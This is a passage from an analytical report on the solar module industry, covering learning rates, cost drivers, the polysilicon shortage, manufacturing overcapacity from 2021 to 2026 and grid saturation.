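| 2005 to 2011 | $4.50 to $1.50 | 5 to 87 | 4.1 | 23% |
| 2011 to 2020 | $1.50 to $0.19 | 87 to 891 | 3.4 | 46% |
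| 2005 to 2020 | $4.50 to $0.19 | 5 to 891 | 7.5 | 34% |

These calculations are rough because they compare average prices with a spot price, but they help explain why published estimates range from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. The choice of years matters a great deal. An estimate that starts in 2008 counts the end of the polysilicon shortage as learning, and one based on prices in a glut counts the drop in manufacturers' margins as learning too. Kavlak and colleagues use costs instead of prices for this reason, though costs are harder to obtain.

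A more basic problem is that cumulative production increases over time. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate m, for any reason, while cumulative production Q grows at a continuous rate g. Then cost is proportional to Q^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g. A technology that improves steadily with time will therefore appear to follow Wright's law, and its learning rate will appear to rise if production growth slows. Solar fits this description fairly well. Prices fell by about 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and 20 percent a year from 2011 to 2020, while growth in cumulative production slowed from 61 to 29 percent a year.

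The difference would be large for an industry that doubled its cumulative production every year. If a learning rate of 46 percent held, module prices would fall 46 percent a year. If the price decline depended only on time, it would stay at about 20 percent a year however quickly companies built factories. The actual decline would probably be between these two rates, because larger factories lower costs but laboratory research takes time.

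### What made modules cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in module costs with an engineering model. It adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the plant for each wafer, then divides by the watts that wafer provides, after allowing for breakage and defects. Plant costs, which include labour, electricity and equipment, fall by 17 percent per module when a factory's output doubles. The factors multiply one another, so the effect of each depends on the rest. The model therefore bases each factor's contribution on the logarithm of its change, so that the contributions add up to the total fall in cost.

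| Cause | Share of cost decline, 1980 to 2001 | Share of cost decline, 2001 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Less silicon per area of wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Fewer defects and breakages | 7% | 7% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

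The typical factory grew from 13 MW a year in 2001 to 1,000 MW in 2012, which made factory size the largest single cause of falling panel costs during China's rise. Over the longer period from 1980 to 2012, research and development accounted for 59 percent of the decline, economies of scale for 22 percent, and small improvements learned from repeating the same work for only 7 percent. These categories involve judgement, since Kavlak and colleagues had to decide, for example, that larger wafers came from research rather than practice.

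They also estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60 percent of the decline, by giving companies a reason to build larger factories and pay for research. The 60 percent figure assumes that private companies did half of the effective research. Even if private research had achieved nothing, market policies would still account for roughly a third of the decline.

Falling input prices can be mistaken for learning. Silicon contributed little to the change in costs between 2001 and 2012 because its price rose during the shortage but ended at $26 per kilogram, compared with $36 at the start. Moving production to China had a larger effect. The IEA estimated in 2022 that making modules cost 35 percent less there than in Europe. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that equals the saving from almost two doublings of cumulative production, but an industry can make such a move only once.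 The gap comes partly from lower wages and energy prices and partly from larger factories and nearby suppliers.

The effect of manufacturing subsidies is harder to isolate, because subsidised loans and land reduce a company's costs without reducing the labour and materials it uses. Cheap electricity alone lowers a module's cost only slightly. The Chinese provinces that make most of the world's polysilicon pay almost 30 percent less for power than the world industrial average, and electricity is over 40 percent of the cost of polysilicon. At average power prices, polysilicon would cost about 17 percent more. Silicon made up 14 percent of a module's cost in 2012, so the module would have cost only 2 to 3 percent more, plus a little for ingots and wafers.

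The first of three notable technical changes after 2012 was a better saw for slicing silicon ingots. Manufacturers had used a wire carrying an abrasive liquid, which wasted about half of the silicon. Wire with diamonds fixed to it wastes less, and it was widely used by 2018. Together with thinner wafers, larger ingots and better cells, it helped reduce polysilicon use per watt by almost 60 percent between 2010 and 2021. But the direct saving was small. Silicon cost only $0.14 per watt in 2012, so using 60 percent less would have saved about $0.08.

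Manufacturers also switched to monocrystalline wafers, cut from a single crystal. Most had previously used multicrystalline wafers, made by casting molten silicon into a block of many crystals. Monocrystalline wafers take about three times as much energy to make but produce more efficient cells. China encouraged the change through its Top Runner programme, which from 2015 reserved some subsidised projects for high-efficiency modules. Multicrystalline wafers dominated until 2018, but by 2020 monocrystalline modules made up 82 percent of crystalline silicon production in the IEA PVPS countries.

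The third change was the PERC cell (passivated emitter and rear cell), which has an extra rear layer that reflects unabsorbed light back into the silicon. Scientific American dates the design to the late 1980s, but it began to replace the older standard cell only around 2015. It took more than two decades to get from the laboratory to mass production, whereas the number of factories could grow severalfold in a few years.

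Higher efficiency reduces every part of the cost per watt, since the same glass, frame and labour then yield more power. In the model of Kavlak and colleagues, a 25 percent increase in efficiency reduces module cost by 20 percent. Factories ten times as large, no defects, and a 25 percent improvement in everything else would together bring the modelled cost to 44 percent of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 per watt. The price in January 2021 was less than half of that.

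## 2021 to 2024: the fastest expansion and the overcapacity it left

World capacity for making modules grew from 327 GW a year at the end of 2020 to 1,405 GW at the end of 2024, an average of 44 percent a year. Wafer capacity grew by 59 percent a year, from 218 to 1,395 GW, doubling about every 18 months. Module capacity had grown about as fast between 2008 and 2011, but the industry was then roughly one-twentieth the size. By the end of 2024, factories could make more than twice as many panels as the world installed, and manufacturers were selling panels for less than they cost to make.

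### The polysilicon shortage of 2021 and 2022

Polysilicon became scarce in the second half of 2020 and held back the industry in 2021. PV Tech's *PV industry grew to 191GW in 2021 as new production-led paradigm unfolds* calls it the only bottleneck of that year, since there was no meaningful shortage of wafer, cell or module capacity. Wafer makers probably made the shortage worse by nearly doubling their capacity, which increased demand for the same limited supply of polysilicon.

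The spot price of silicon passed $16 per kilogram around March 2021 and reached $32 in January 2022. It peaked at about $38 that July, after a fire at a Chinese plant, government limits on electricity use and maintenance shutdowns. Module prices rose from 19 cents per watt in January 2021 to 26 cents in October and were still at that level in mid-2022. The shortage did far less damage than the 2008 shortage because manufacturers now needed only 2.3 grams of silicon per watt. At $38 per kilogram, silicon cost 9 cents per watt, compared with about $4 per watt at the 2008 peak. World solar additions still grew by 35 percent in 2022, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2023* (2023).

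High prices attracted new producers. China had 12 polysilicon manufacturers in January 2022 and 15 at the end of the year, and five more companies entered in 2023. Some of the new producers were module makers, such as Trina Solar, that wanted their own supply. The coming surplus was already visible. EnergyTrend's *Polysilicon: Significant Release of Production capacity* calculated that the plants planned for 2023 could supply more than 450 GW of installations, compared with its forecast of about 355 GW installed worldwide.

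The new plants ended the shortage abruptly. In October 2022 Izumi Kaizuka, an analyst at the Japanese consultancy RTS, predicted in pv magazine's *IEA PVPS expects polysilicon prices to stabilize by end of 2023* (2022) that world polysilicon capacity would double in 2022 and prices would settle by the end of 2023. The price fell from about $35 at the time of the prediction to $16 in January 2023 and about $7 in June, a drop of 80 percent in eight months.

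### Capacity at each stage

The table gives year-end capacity and annual output, with growth in capacity over the previous year in brackets. An asterisk marks growth of 80 percent or more. Polysilicon is in millions of tonnes, including the small share that goes to the chip industry, and everything else is in gigawatts. The figures come from four annual reports: IEA PVPS (2022), IEA PVPS (2023), IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2024* (2024) and IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). These draw on RTS surveys and data from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA). The utilisation rates, most of the growth rates and a few of the Chinese figures are calculated from the reports' numbers.

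| Stage | Year | World capacity | World output | Utilisation | Chinese capacity | Chinese output | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2022 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 74% | 1.16 (88%*) | 0.86 | 74% |
| | 2023 | 2.49 (84%*) | 1.61 | 65% | 2.30 (98%*) | 1.47 | 64% |
| | 2024 | 3.25 (31%) | 1.96 | 60% | – | 1.82 | – |
| Wafers | 2021 | 415 (90%*) | 233 | 56% | – | 227 | – |
| | 2022 | 687 (66%) | 381 | 55% | 673 | 371 | 55% |
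| | 2023 | 974 (42%) | 682 | 70% | 950 (41%) | 668 | 70% |
| | 2024 | 1,395 (43%) | 804 | 58% | 1,349 (42%) | 776 | 58% |
| Cells | 2021 | 441 | 241 | 55% | 360 (80%*) | 198 | 55% |
| | 2022 | 599 (36%) | 394 | 66% | 506 (41%) | 331 | 65% |
| | 2023 | 1,032 (72%) | 644 | 62% | 930 (84%*) | 591 | 64% |
| | 2024 | 1,427 (38%) | 753 | 53% | 1,302 (40%) | 678 | 52% |
| Modules | 2021 | 483 (48%) | 242 | 50% | 359 | 182 | 51% |
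| | 2022 | 717 (48%) | 379 | 53% | 552 (54%) | 295 | 53% |
| | 2023 | 1,103 (54%) | 612 | 56% | 920 (67%) | 510 | 55% |
| | 2024 | 1,405 (27%) | 726 | 52% | 1,156 (26%) | 627 | 54% |

Chinese polysilicon capacity came closest to doubling every year, rising from about 0.62 million tonnes at the end of 2021 to 1.16 million at the end of 2022 and 2.3 million at the end of 2023. Polysilicon had been the slowest stage to expand in the 2000s, so this is good evidence that chemical plants can expand quickly. JinkoSolar, the largest module maker in 2024, also came close to doubling its output twice, from 21 GW of modules in 2021 to 40 GW in 2022 and 84 GW in 2023, but it made only 90 GW in 2024.

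No stage sustained this pace worldwide. Wafer capacity grew fastest in 2021, while polysilicon, cell and module capacity all grew fastest in 2023. Each surge relied partly on spare capacity elsewhere in the chain. In 2021, for example, wafer makers could expand ahead of the polysilicon supply and wait for it to catch up. An industry that doubled every year would need all its stages to grow that fast at the same time.

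Estimates of the 2023 expansion vary. In January 2024, the IEA estimated that manufacturers had built 330 GW of capacity in 2023, for a total of almost 800 GW (S&P Global, 2024). A later IEA report put the year's new module capacity at almost 500 GW, nearly 440 GW of it in China, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Finds Enough PV Manufacturing Capacity To Meet Net Zero*. The IEA PVPS series implies 386 GW. The Hindu's *Solar cell manufacturing to outstrip global demand by 2024* cites an International Solar Alliance report in which wafer, cell and module capacity all nearly doubled in 2023, but the table supports that only for cells in China.

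IEA PVPS put competitive module capacity, which leaves out old and idle lines, at about 380 GW in 2021, 500 GW in 2022 and 700 to 800 GW in 2023. On that basis, utilisation was 64 percent in 2021, 76 percent in 2022 and between 77 and 87 percent in 2023, so modern lines were fairly busy in the year prices collapsed.

### How fast factories went up, and what they cost

The timing of the expansion roughly indicates how long plants took to build. Polysilicon prices were climbing by early 2021, and Chinese polysilicon capacity nearly doubled in both 2022 and 2023. This is consistent with the 18 to 24 months that existing producers needed to expand in the 2000s. The new entrants were probably no slower, since they opened large plants within about two years of the price rise.

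Wafer and module plants can be quicker. JinkoSolar was still planning an ingot and wafer plant in Vietnam in 2022, and the plant made 7 GW of wafers in 2023. In the United States, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 introduced tax credits for each solar component made in the country. Eight companies added 20 GW a year of American module capacity in 2023, within 17 months of the law, although some of them may have started planning before it passed. American wafer production took longer. By 2023 the Korean company Hanwha had announced a 3.3 GW plant in Georgia to make ingots, wafers, cells and modules, but the ingot and wafer lines were due to start only by the end of 2025.

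According to IEA figures reported in GreentechLead's *IEA: Solar PV industry cancels projects worth $25 bn*, companies cancelled plans for about 300 GW of polysilicon capacity and 200 GW of wafer capacity, together worth around $25 billion. This implies an average cost of about $50 million per gigawatt of annual capacity at one stage of production.

The second method uses total investment. EnergyTrend reports that the IEA put spending on new solar factories in 2023 at $80 billion, about twice as much as in 2022. In the IEA PVPS series, new capacity in 2023 was about 515 GW for polysilicon (at 2.2 grams per watt), 287 GW for wafers, 433 GW for cells and 386 GW for modules, roughly 1,600 GW in total. Dividing $80 billion by this total again gives an average of about $50 million per gigawatt per stage. The match is partly luck, because some of the money paid for plants that opened in 2024, but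 both methods suggest that a complete chain from polysilicon to modules cost around $200 million per gigawatt of annual output.

In 2006, polysilicon plants alone cost about $1 billion per gigawatt, about twenty times the later average of $50 million. Thinner wafers and better cells account for a factor of five, because they cut silicon use from 10 to 2 grams per watt. If the $50 million average applies to polysilicon, cheaper plants account for the remaining factor of four.

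Factories this cheap could pay for themselves very quickly while prices were high. In 2022, a gigawatt of modules sold for about $250 million, more than it cost to build the factories for every production step at a capacity of one gigawatt a year. At December 2024 prices, those factories would have taken over two and a half years to earn back that cost, even with no operating expenses.

### Who paid

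Panel buyers paid for a large part of the expansion through the high prices of 2021 and 2022. China's 2022 polysilicon output of 857,000 tonnes was worth about $28 billion at $33 per kilogram, but would have been worth about $6 billion at the mid-2023 price. The shortage brought polysilicon producers roughly $20 billion extra in 2022, when the world invested about $40 billion in solar factories. The $20 billion is an upper estimate, because some polysilicon was sold under contracts below the spot price.

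Chinese manufacturers also raised money on the stock market by issuing shares and convertible bonds, until regulators tightened the rules for such fundraising in August 2023. Provincial and city governments continued the support they had offered since the 2000s and competed with one another for factories, as each had reason to want a plant in its own area even if the country already had too many. Stock market funding and local government support helped companies expand beyond what they could have paid for from profits.

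Governments elsewhere also subsidised solar manufacturing. The American tax credit for polysilicon is $3 per kilogram, about two-thirds of the world spot price in December 2024. India pays manufacturers according to output and keeps a list of approved module suppliers that favours domestic producers. By the end of 2024 India could make 61 GW of modules a year and the United States 42 GW.

### The near-doubling of 2023

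Annual additions grew by 93 percent in 2023 according to IEA PVPS and by 85 percent according to SolarPower Europe figures reported in GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. Almost all of the acceleration came from China. The figures below combine IEA PVPS totals with the Chinese share for 2022, the 2023 split from *Trends in PV Applications 2024* (Masson, de l'Epine and Kaizuka, 2024), and the Chinese figure for 2024 from pv magazine's *2025: A landmark year for solar energy* (2025).

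| Annual additions, GW | 2022 | 2023 | Growth | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 106 | 277 | 161% | 357 | 29% |
| Rest of world | 130 | 179 | 38% | 244 | 36% |
| World | 236 | 456 | 93% | 601 | 32% |

IEA PVPS puts world growth in 2024 at 29 percent, probably because it had revised its 2023 total upwards. Growth outside China hardly changed between the two years.

Several factors favored new solar farms in China in 2023. Module prices fell from about 22 cents per watt in January to 11.5 cents in December. High prices had delayed many large ground-mounted solar farms in 2021 and 2022, and EnergyTrend expected developers to build them once panels became affordable, forecasting that such installations would grow by 120 percent. The government was also promoting very large wind and solar bases. Interest rates fell from January 2023, and new solar farms could generate electricity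 more cheaply than coal plants in most provinces, according to an IEA summary in Evwind's *China’s solar photovoltaic (PV) capacity nearly triples*. According to IEA PVPS, China also enlarged its home market to absorb its own overcapacity (pv magazine, *Solar manufacturing facing substantial pressures, says IEA-PVPS*, 2024).

The factories could increase output because many of them had been short of silicon. Wafer output rose by 79 percent in 2023, as capacity grew by 42 percent and utilisation rose from 55 to 70 percent. Module production rose by 62 percent and recorded installations by 93 percent, so installations went from 62 percent of the year's module production in 2022 to 75 percent in 2023. Some of the panels installed in 2023 may have come out of storage, although the world still had an estimated 150 GW of unsold modules, according to Evwind's *Global photovoltaic capacity will reach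 1.6 TW in 2023*. Changes in statistical coverage may also explain some of the difference in growth.

Most of these causes, such as developers building delayed solar farms, could operate only once. Module prices fell by 11 cents per watt during 2023, and a second fall of that size would have brought them nearly to zero. In 2024 they fell by about 4 cents. For annual additions to double again, they would have had to rise by 456 GW in 2024, but they rose by 145 GW.

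Limited demand, rather than factory capacity, was probably the main obstacle to a second doubling. Doubling again would have taken about 910 GW of modules, more than the competitive capacity of 2023 but much less than the 1,405 GW of nameplate capacity at the end of 2024, and manufacturers cancelled or postponed projects and slowed production because they lacked buyers. IEA PVPS, quoted in PV Tech's *IEA PVPS report: Low module prices keep solar competitive as overcapacity persists*, attributes the gap between demand and capacity in 2023 to constraints in markets such as the United States, India, Korea and Australia. In 2024, long waits for grid upgrades delayed projects in several countries, Spain had more than 650 hours of negative electricity prices, and over 20 Chinese provinces required new wind and solar projects to include energy storage, which made them more expensive.

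### Selling below cost

In 2024 the world had 2.3 times as much module capacity as it needed for the 601 GW it installed, and 2.7 times as much polysilicon capacity. Prices continued to fall at every stage. Polysilicon ended the year at $4.42 per kilogram. Cells fell to 3.3 cents per watt, from 10 cents in January 2023. Wafer prices were so low that every wafer manufacturer lost money.

A standard module sold for 7.8 cents per watt in December 2024, when CPIA put the minimum cost of making one at about 9.5 cents per watt, including tax. The quoted price may exclude tax. Without China's 13 percent value-added tax, the cost was about 8.4 cents, still 8 percent above the price. JinkoSolar shipped 93 GW of modules in 2024. At that volume, selling at one cent per watt below cost would lose it over $900 million a year.

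The IEA found that even integrated manufacturers, the most profitable type of company in the previous decade, had negative net margins. The largest Chinese companies cut their workforces by 31 percent in 2024, and the financial losses continued into 2025. By the end of May 2024, at least nine of China's 17 polysilicon producers had reportedly halted plant operations for maintenance or other reasons. *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2025) describes the situation as "involution", a term now common in China for competition that exhausts everyone taking part.

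Cheaper polysilicon explains less than half of the fall in module prices between July 2022 and December 2024. Modules became 18 cents per watt cheaper, and polysilicon accounted for about 8 cents of that. The rest came from lower prices for other inputs, better technology and the loss of manufacturers' margins.

### Why manufacturers built too much

The shortage gave companies a strong reason to expand, but each decided separately, and the new plants opened one to two years later. A company that held back would have lost market share without preventing the surplus. The owner of an existing plant usually keeps it running as long as the price covers materials, electricity and wages, even if it does not cover the original investment. Falling prices therefore reduced new investment faster than they reduced production.

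A change in cell technology added to the surplus. In 2022 about 88 percent of cells were PERC, a design that had spread from around 2015. Manufacturers then switched to TOPCon cells, which are more efficient because a very thin oxide layer beneath the rear contacts reduces electrical losses. TOPCon's share rose from 9 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, while PERC's fell to around 20 percent. Companies that wanted to keep up needed new or rebuilt lines, but many PERC lines were still counted as capacity. World cell capacity grew by 828 GW between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, more than the 753 GW of cells made in 2024.

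So some of the apparent overcapacity was equipment that had become obsolete within a few years. Growth in capacity therefore overstates growth in useful capital. An industry that replaces its machines this often has to spend part of its investment just to maintain its competitive output.

### The dispute over "overcapacity"

The United States and the European Union accuse China of subsidising factories far beyond what the market needs and exporting the surplus at prices other producers cannot match. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, made this case on a visit to China in April 2024, and the US government raised its tariff on Chinese solar cells from 25 to 50 percent that year. It also began collecting duties on panels from Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Cambodia, after finding that manufacturers there were circumventing existing duties on Chinese products. The European Union passed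 a law in 2024 that aims for 40 percent of clean-energy products to be made in Europe by 2030. Separately, the United States has barred goods from Xinjiang, a major polysilicon region, since June 2022 on the presumption that they are made with forced labour.

China rejects the charge of overcapacity. *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge* (2026), a China Daily opinion article by Zhang Monan, cites a Ministry of Commerce position paper arguing that capacity should be judged by global supply and demand, growth potential and business performance, not by comparing a country's output with its own consumption. Zhang points out that Germany exports many of its cars and that Airbus and Boeing build aircraft for the whole world, but accepts that real overcapacity can exist in individual sectors.

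The ministry is right that exports alone do not prove overcapacity, but its own criteria point to overcapacity in solar in 2024. World capacity was more than double world demand, and most manufacturers were losing money. Chinese companies also complained, and one major module maker asked the government to crack down on competitors selling at unfair prices and to reform tenders decided on price alone.

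It is less clear whether subsidies caused the surplus. Local support made factories cheaper to build and probably kept weak companies in business, but the profits of 2021 and 2022 would have attracted much investment anyway. Capacity also sat idle outside China, where module factories had a capacity of 249 GW at the end of 2024 and made 99 GW that year, a utilisation of 40 percent, compared with 54 percent in China. Many of these factories were new, which lowers the figure, but the American and Indian governments also paid companies to add capacity that the world as a whole did not need.

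Low prices helped buyers but hurt shareholders, workers who lost their jobs and manufacturers outside China, although Chinese officials and commentators also argue that cheap panels benefit everyone. Modules cost about 14 cents per watt less in mid-2024 than at the end of 2022, a saving of over $80 billion on 601 GW of installations. Tariffs kept American buyers from receiving the full saving. Buyers also came to depend more heavily on China, whose share of module production rose from 75 percent in 2021 to 86 percent in 2024 and whose share of polysilicon production reached 93 percent.

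How soon demand catches up with manufacturing capacity depends on how fast it grows. The IEA calculated that the module factories that existed in 2023 could already meet 2030 demand in its scenario for net zero emissions by 2050, so even a very ambitious climate policy would have left some of them idle for years. If annual solar additions grew by 30 percent a year from 601 GW, they would exceed 2024 module capacity in a little over three years. At 16 percent, the growth rate in 2025, that would take nearly six years.

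## 2025 and 2026: slower growth and idle factories

World solar additions reached a record in 2025 and are falling in 2026, probably by about 15 percent. IEA PVPS counts 698 GW of additions in 2025, 16 percent more than in 2024, and SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, 12 percent more. Total installed capacity grew much faster than annual additions did, by 31 percent on IEA PVPS's figures and by about 28 percent, to slightly above 3 TW, on SolarPower Europe's. Solar panels generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, roughly 30 percent more than IRENA's total for 2024, although the two totals come from different organisations.

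Growth in 2025 was already concentrated in China and India. IEA PVPS's total for annual additions rose by 96 GW, of which China contributed 58 GW and India about 24 GW. Additions in all other countries combined grew by about 7 percent. They fell in the United States, Brazil, Pakistan and Japan, and barely changed in the European Union.

### The fall in 2026

SolarPower Europe, the IEA and the research firm BloombergNEF all forecast a fall in additions for 2026. In the figures below, PV Tech is the source for SolarPower Europe, Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) for the IEA, and Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) for BloombergNEF. SolarPower Europe's 2026 figure is calculated from the percentage fall it forecast.

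| Forecaster | 2025, GW | 2026 forecast, GW | Change | 2030 forecast, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarPower Europe | 664 | 611 | −8% | – |
| IEA (November) | 634 | 547 | −14% | 632 |
| BloombergNEF (30 November) | 655 | 556 | −15% | 658 |

SolarPower Europe's forecast is the oldest of the three, and its low scenario was a fall of 25 percent. BloombergNEF cut its forecast from 649 GW in August to 584 GW in October and 556 GW at the end of November. The IEA PVPS series shows only one earlier fall in world additions, from 32 GW in 2011 to 30 GW in 2012.

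The whole decline comes from China. BloombergNEF expects Chinese additions to fall 37 percent, from 383 to 243 GW, while additions elsewhere rise 15 percent, from 272 to 313 GW. SolarPower Europe had expected Chinese additions to fall only 24 percent.

Official data now make a 24 percent fall look far too optimistic. China added 110.83 GW in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 240.27 GW a year earlier, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports another 12.86 GW, apparently for October. These figures largely follow the AC convention, under which China added 315 GW in 2025. A 24 percent fall for the year would require China to install about 116 GW in November and December. Even the 37 percent fall that BloombergNEF expects would require about 76 GW, slightly more than China installed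 in the last quarter of 2025. Chinese developers finish many projects in December, but the final figure could well be lower than BloombergNEF expects.

The 54 percent fall exaggerates the slowdown, because a rush to beat a deadline greatly increased additions in the first half of 2025. In July 2026, by contrast, China added 13.73 GW, 43 percent more than in July 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s installed solar power generating capacity surpasses coal power* (2026). Averaging 2025 and 2026 removes most of the effect of the rush and gives 606 GW a year on BloombergNEF's figures, almost the same as the 602 GW that IEA PVPS gives for 2024. So underlying additions have roughly stopped growing, and the timing of Chinese projects explains only part of the fall.

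If additions fall by 15 percent on the IEA PVPS count, to about 593 GW, the world fleet will still grow by 20 percent in 2026, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.8 years. Growth has slowed more sharply in China, where the fleet reached 1.33 TW at the end of October, 16.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That implies additions of about 187 GW over twelve months.

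### How China changed what solar plants earn

Until mid-2025, Chinese grid companies bought a guaranteed share of a solar plant's output at a fixed price tied to the local price of coal power, so the owner earned about the same for that power at any time of day. Plants that connected on or after 1 June 2025 must sell their power on the market instead.

The reform left some protection in place. Each province holds auctions for contracts covering part of a new plant's output. Developers bid the price they need, and the lowest bids win. When the average market price for solar power falls below the contract price, the grid company pays the plant the difference, and when it rises above, the plant pays the difference back. The province decides how much output the contracts cover and for how many years. In Shandong, a province with a great deal of solar, the first solar auction in September 2025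 produced a price of 0.225 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with the old coal-linked price of 0.395 yuan.

Plants that connected before the deadline kept terms close to the old ones, so developers had a strong reason to hurry. China installed about 93 GW in May 2025.

The reform hit solar harder than other sources because solar plants in one region all produce at the same hours. They sell most of their power around midday, when the market price has collapsed in provinces with many panels. Joule Post reports that large state-owned developers typically require an annual return of 6.5 percent and other developers 8 percent, and that both groups are deferring projects that fall short.

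A fairly small price fall is enough to do this. To return 6.5 percent a year, a plant that lasts 25 years must earn 8.2 percent of its construction cost annually, after running costs. To return 8 percent, it must earn 9.4 percent. A plant that earned 10 percent at the old price would have satisfied both kinds of developer, but it would satisfy neither if its earnings fell by a fifth, to 8 percent. Cheaper panels can offset only part of this fall, since panels are now a small share of the cost of a solar farm.

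Forecasters expect the effect to last. BloombergNEF has lowered its forecast of world additions in 2030 by more than 200 GW since mid-2025. Reports of the IEA's revision for China differ. Joule Post reports a 5 percent cut to expected renewable growth from 2026 to 2030, while *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a 13 percent cut.

### The shake-out

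Demand weakened when manufacturers were already losing money. IEA PVPS puts their cumulative losses since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion. After large layoffs in 2024, they cut about 40,000 more jobs in 2025. *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the leading listed Chinese companies together expected to lose more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first half of 2026. The losses extended from polysilicon to modules and glass.

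Polysilicon prices rose by roughly half in 2025 and then lost the whole gain in 2026. At the end of 2024 the price was $4.42 per kilogram, or about 32 yuan. In late July 2026 it was 30 to 32 yuan, after falling more than 40 percent since the start of the year, according to the digest in Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). That implies a January price above 50 yuan. Producers had hoped that a government campaign against price wars would remove surplus plants, but little supported the higher price once it became clear that most of the plants were still there and demand was falling.

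In August 2026 eight large polysilicon producers, including Tongwei, GCL Tech and Daqo, signed a pact to stop selling below cost and to phase out outdated capacity (Willis, 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders*). Such a pact is hard to maintain, because a producer with an idle plant can still gain by selling below full cost. The producers must also agree on how to calculate cost, since a company that ignores the original price of its plant can report a much lower cost than one that includes it.

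Chinese regulators have tried to supply that definition. In September, Caixin Global described measures that set common rules for calculating costs, which give regulators a basis for punishing sales below cost. The measures also tighten limits on energy use, which would force inefficient plants to upgrade or close. The ministry of industry and other agencies had issued three mandatory standards in July. These apply from 1 January 2027, so their effect on capacity is still to come.

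There is little evidence that much capacity has closed so far. Caixin Global's digest puts industry-wide utilisation at about 40 to 60 percent in July 2026, no better than in 2024, with production still high. Companies elsewhere are still adding capacity, and IEA PVPS notes that growth in Indian manufacturing capacity accelerated in 2025. A plant that has stopped for maintenance or to wait for a better price can restart, so it continues to hold down prices until its owner scraps it.

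Unsold panels probably add to the problem. Jäger-Waldau puts 2025 production at 878 GW, about 180 GW more than even IEA PVPS's high count of installations.

IEA PVPS experts estimate that the world would need to install about 1 TW a year to use the capacity of existing factories. After the glut of 2011, demand caught up with module capacity in about four years. This time, the IEA and BloombergNEF both expect solar additions in 2030 to be less than half of the 1,405 GW of modules that factories could make annually at the end of 2024. If they are right, demand will not grow enough to absorb most of the surplus, which will disappear as factories close or become obsolete.

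Almost none of the glut reaches American buyers. In August 2026, on the same day as the polysilicon pact, the United States announced a 15 percent tariff and minimum import prices, including $0.38 per watt for modules and $21 per kilogram for polysilicon. By October, the median American module price had reached $0.385 per watt, about three times the European price.

### Why grids became the bottleneck

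Solar power saturates a grid at midday long before it supplies most of the year's electricity. A capacity factor of 15 percent means a panel's peak output is almost seven times its average output. So if solar supplies 15 percent of a country's electricity over the year, the peak power of its panels equals the country's average demand. On a clear spring day, when people need little heating or cooling, the panels and the plants that must keep running can then produce more than the grid can use.

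In general, with solar's yearly share of electricity s and capacity factor c,

peak power of panels / average demand = s / c

IEA PVPS estimates that the panels in place at the end of 2025 can supply more than 10 percent of world electricity demand. Their combined peak power is 84 percent of the world's average demand of about 3,500 GW. The world's panels never peak together, since half of them are always in darkness, but panels within one country nearly do. Even there, output stays below the combined peak because some panels are dirty, shaded or badly angled. The ratio still shows that midday surpluses can become a problem while solar supplies only a small share of a country's electricity.

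Thirty-five countries can now meet over 10 percent of their demand with solar, up from 18 in 2023. Greece and Spain are above 30 percent before accounting for wasted output, the European Union is near 15 percent and China is above 13 percent. In parts of Australia and some American states, solar can already cover all demand for several hours.

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal at every moment. When solar output is too high, they order some solar plants to produce less, which is called curtailment, and the owners lose the income from the power they would have sold. Prices can also fall below zero, because some plant owners would rather pay buyers to take electricity than switch off. Some coal and nuclear plants are expensive to stop and restart, and some subsidised plants earn a payment for each kilowatt-hour even when the power is worthless.

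Each new solar farm adds most of its output at the hours when power is already cheapest, which reduces the value of existing farms' output and makes each additional panel worth less than the last. Even if panels were free, many projects would still be unprofitable. In China, solar generation rose 15.5 percent over January to July 2026, while total electricity use rose only about 4.7 percent. At those rates, solar has to displace other power plants, which must still be available after sunset.

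Grid connections are another obstacle. A remote solar farm needs a power line and transformers, and if the nearest substation has no spare capacity, developers wait in a queue while the grid company studies and builds upgrades. IEA PVPS attributes part of the American decline in 2025 to shortages of electrical components and slow connections. *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges*, written for pv magazine by Melodie de l'Epine, who leads the IEA PVPS market reports, describes how the obstacles in many countries have shifted from the cost of panels to permits, grid congestion and the risk of curtailment.

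Batteries are the most direct remedy, because they move midday power to the evening. India now requires storage with new large solar farms, and US battery capacity reached 55.7 GW in September 2026, about a fifth of the country's solar capacity. Flexible new demand, such as electric cars that charge at midday, can also help. Solar's maximum share therefore depends on how quickly batteries, power lines and electricity use grow.

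### A pause or the bend of an S-curve?

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. Plotted over time, this makes an S-shape. The most common formula for it is the logistic curve:

F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

F is the size of the fleet, L is its ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when the fleet reaches half of its ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is

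(dF/dt) / F = k(1 − F/L)

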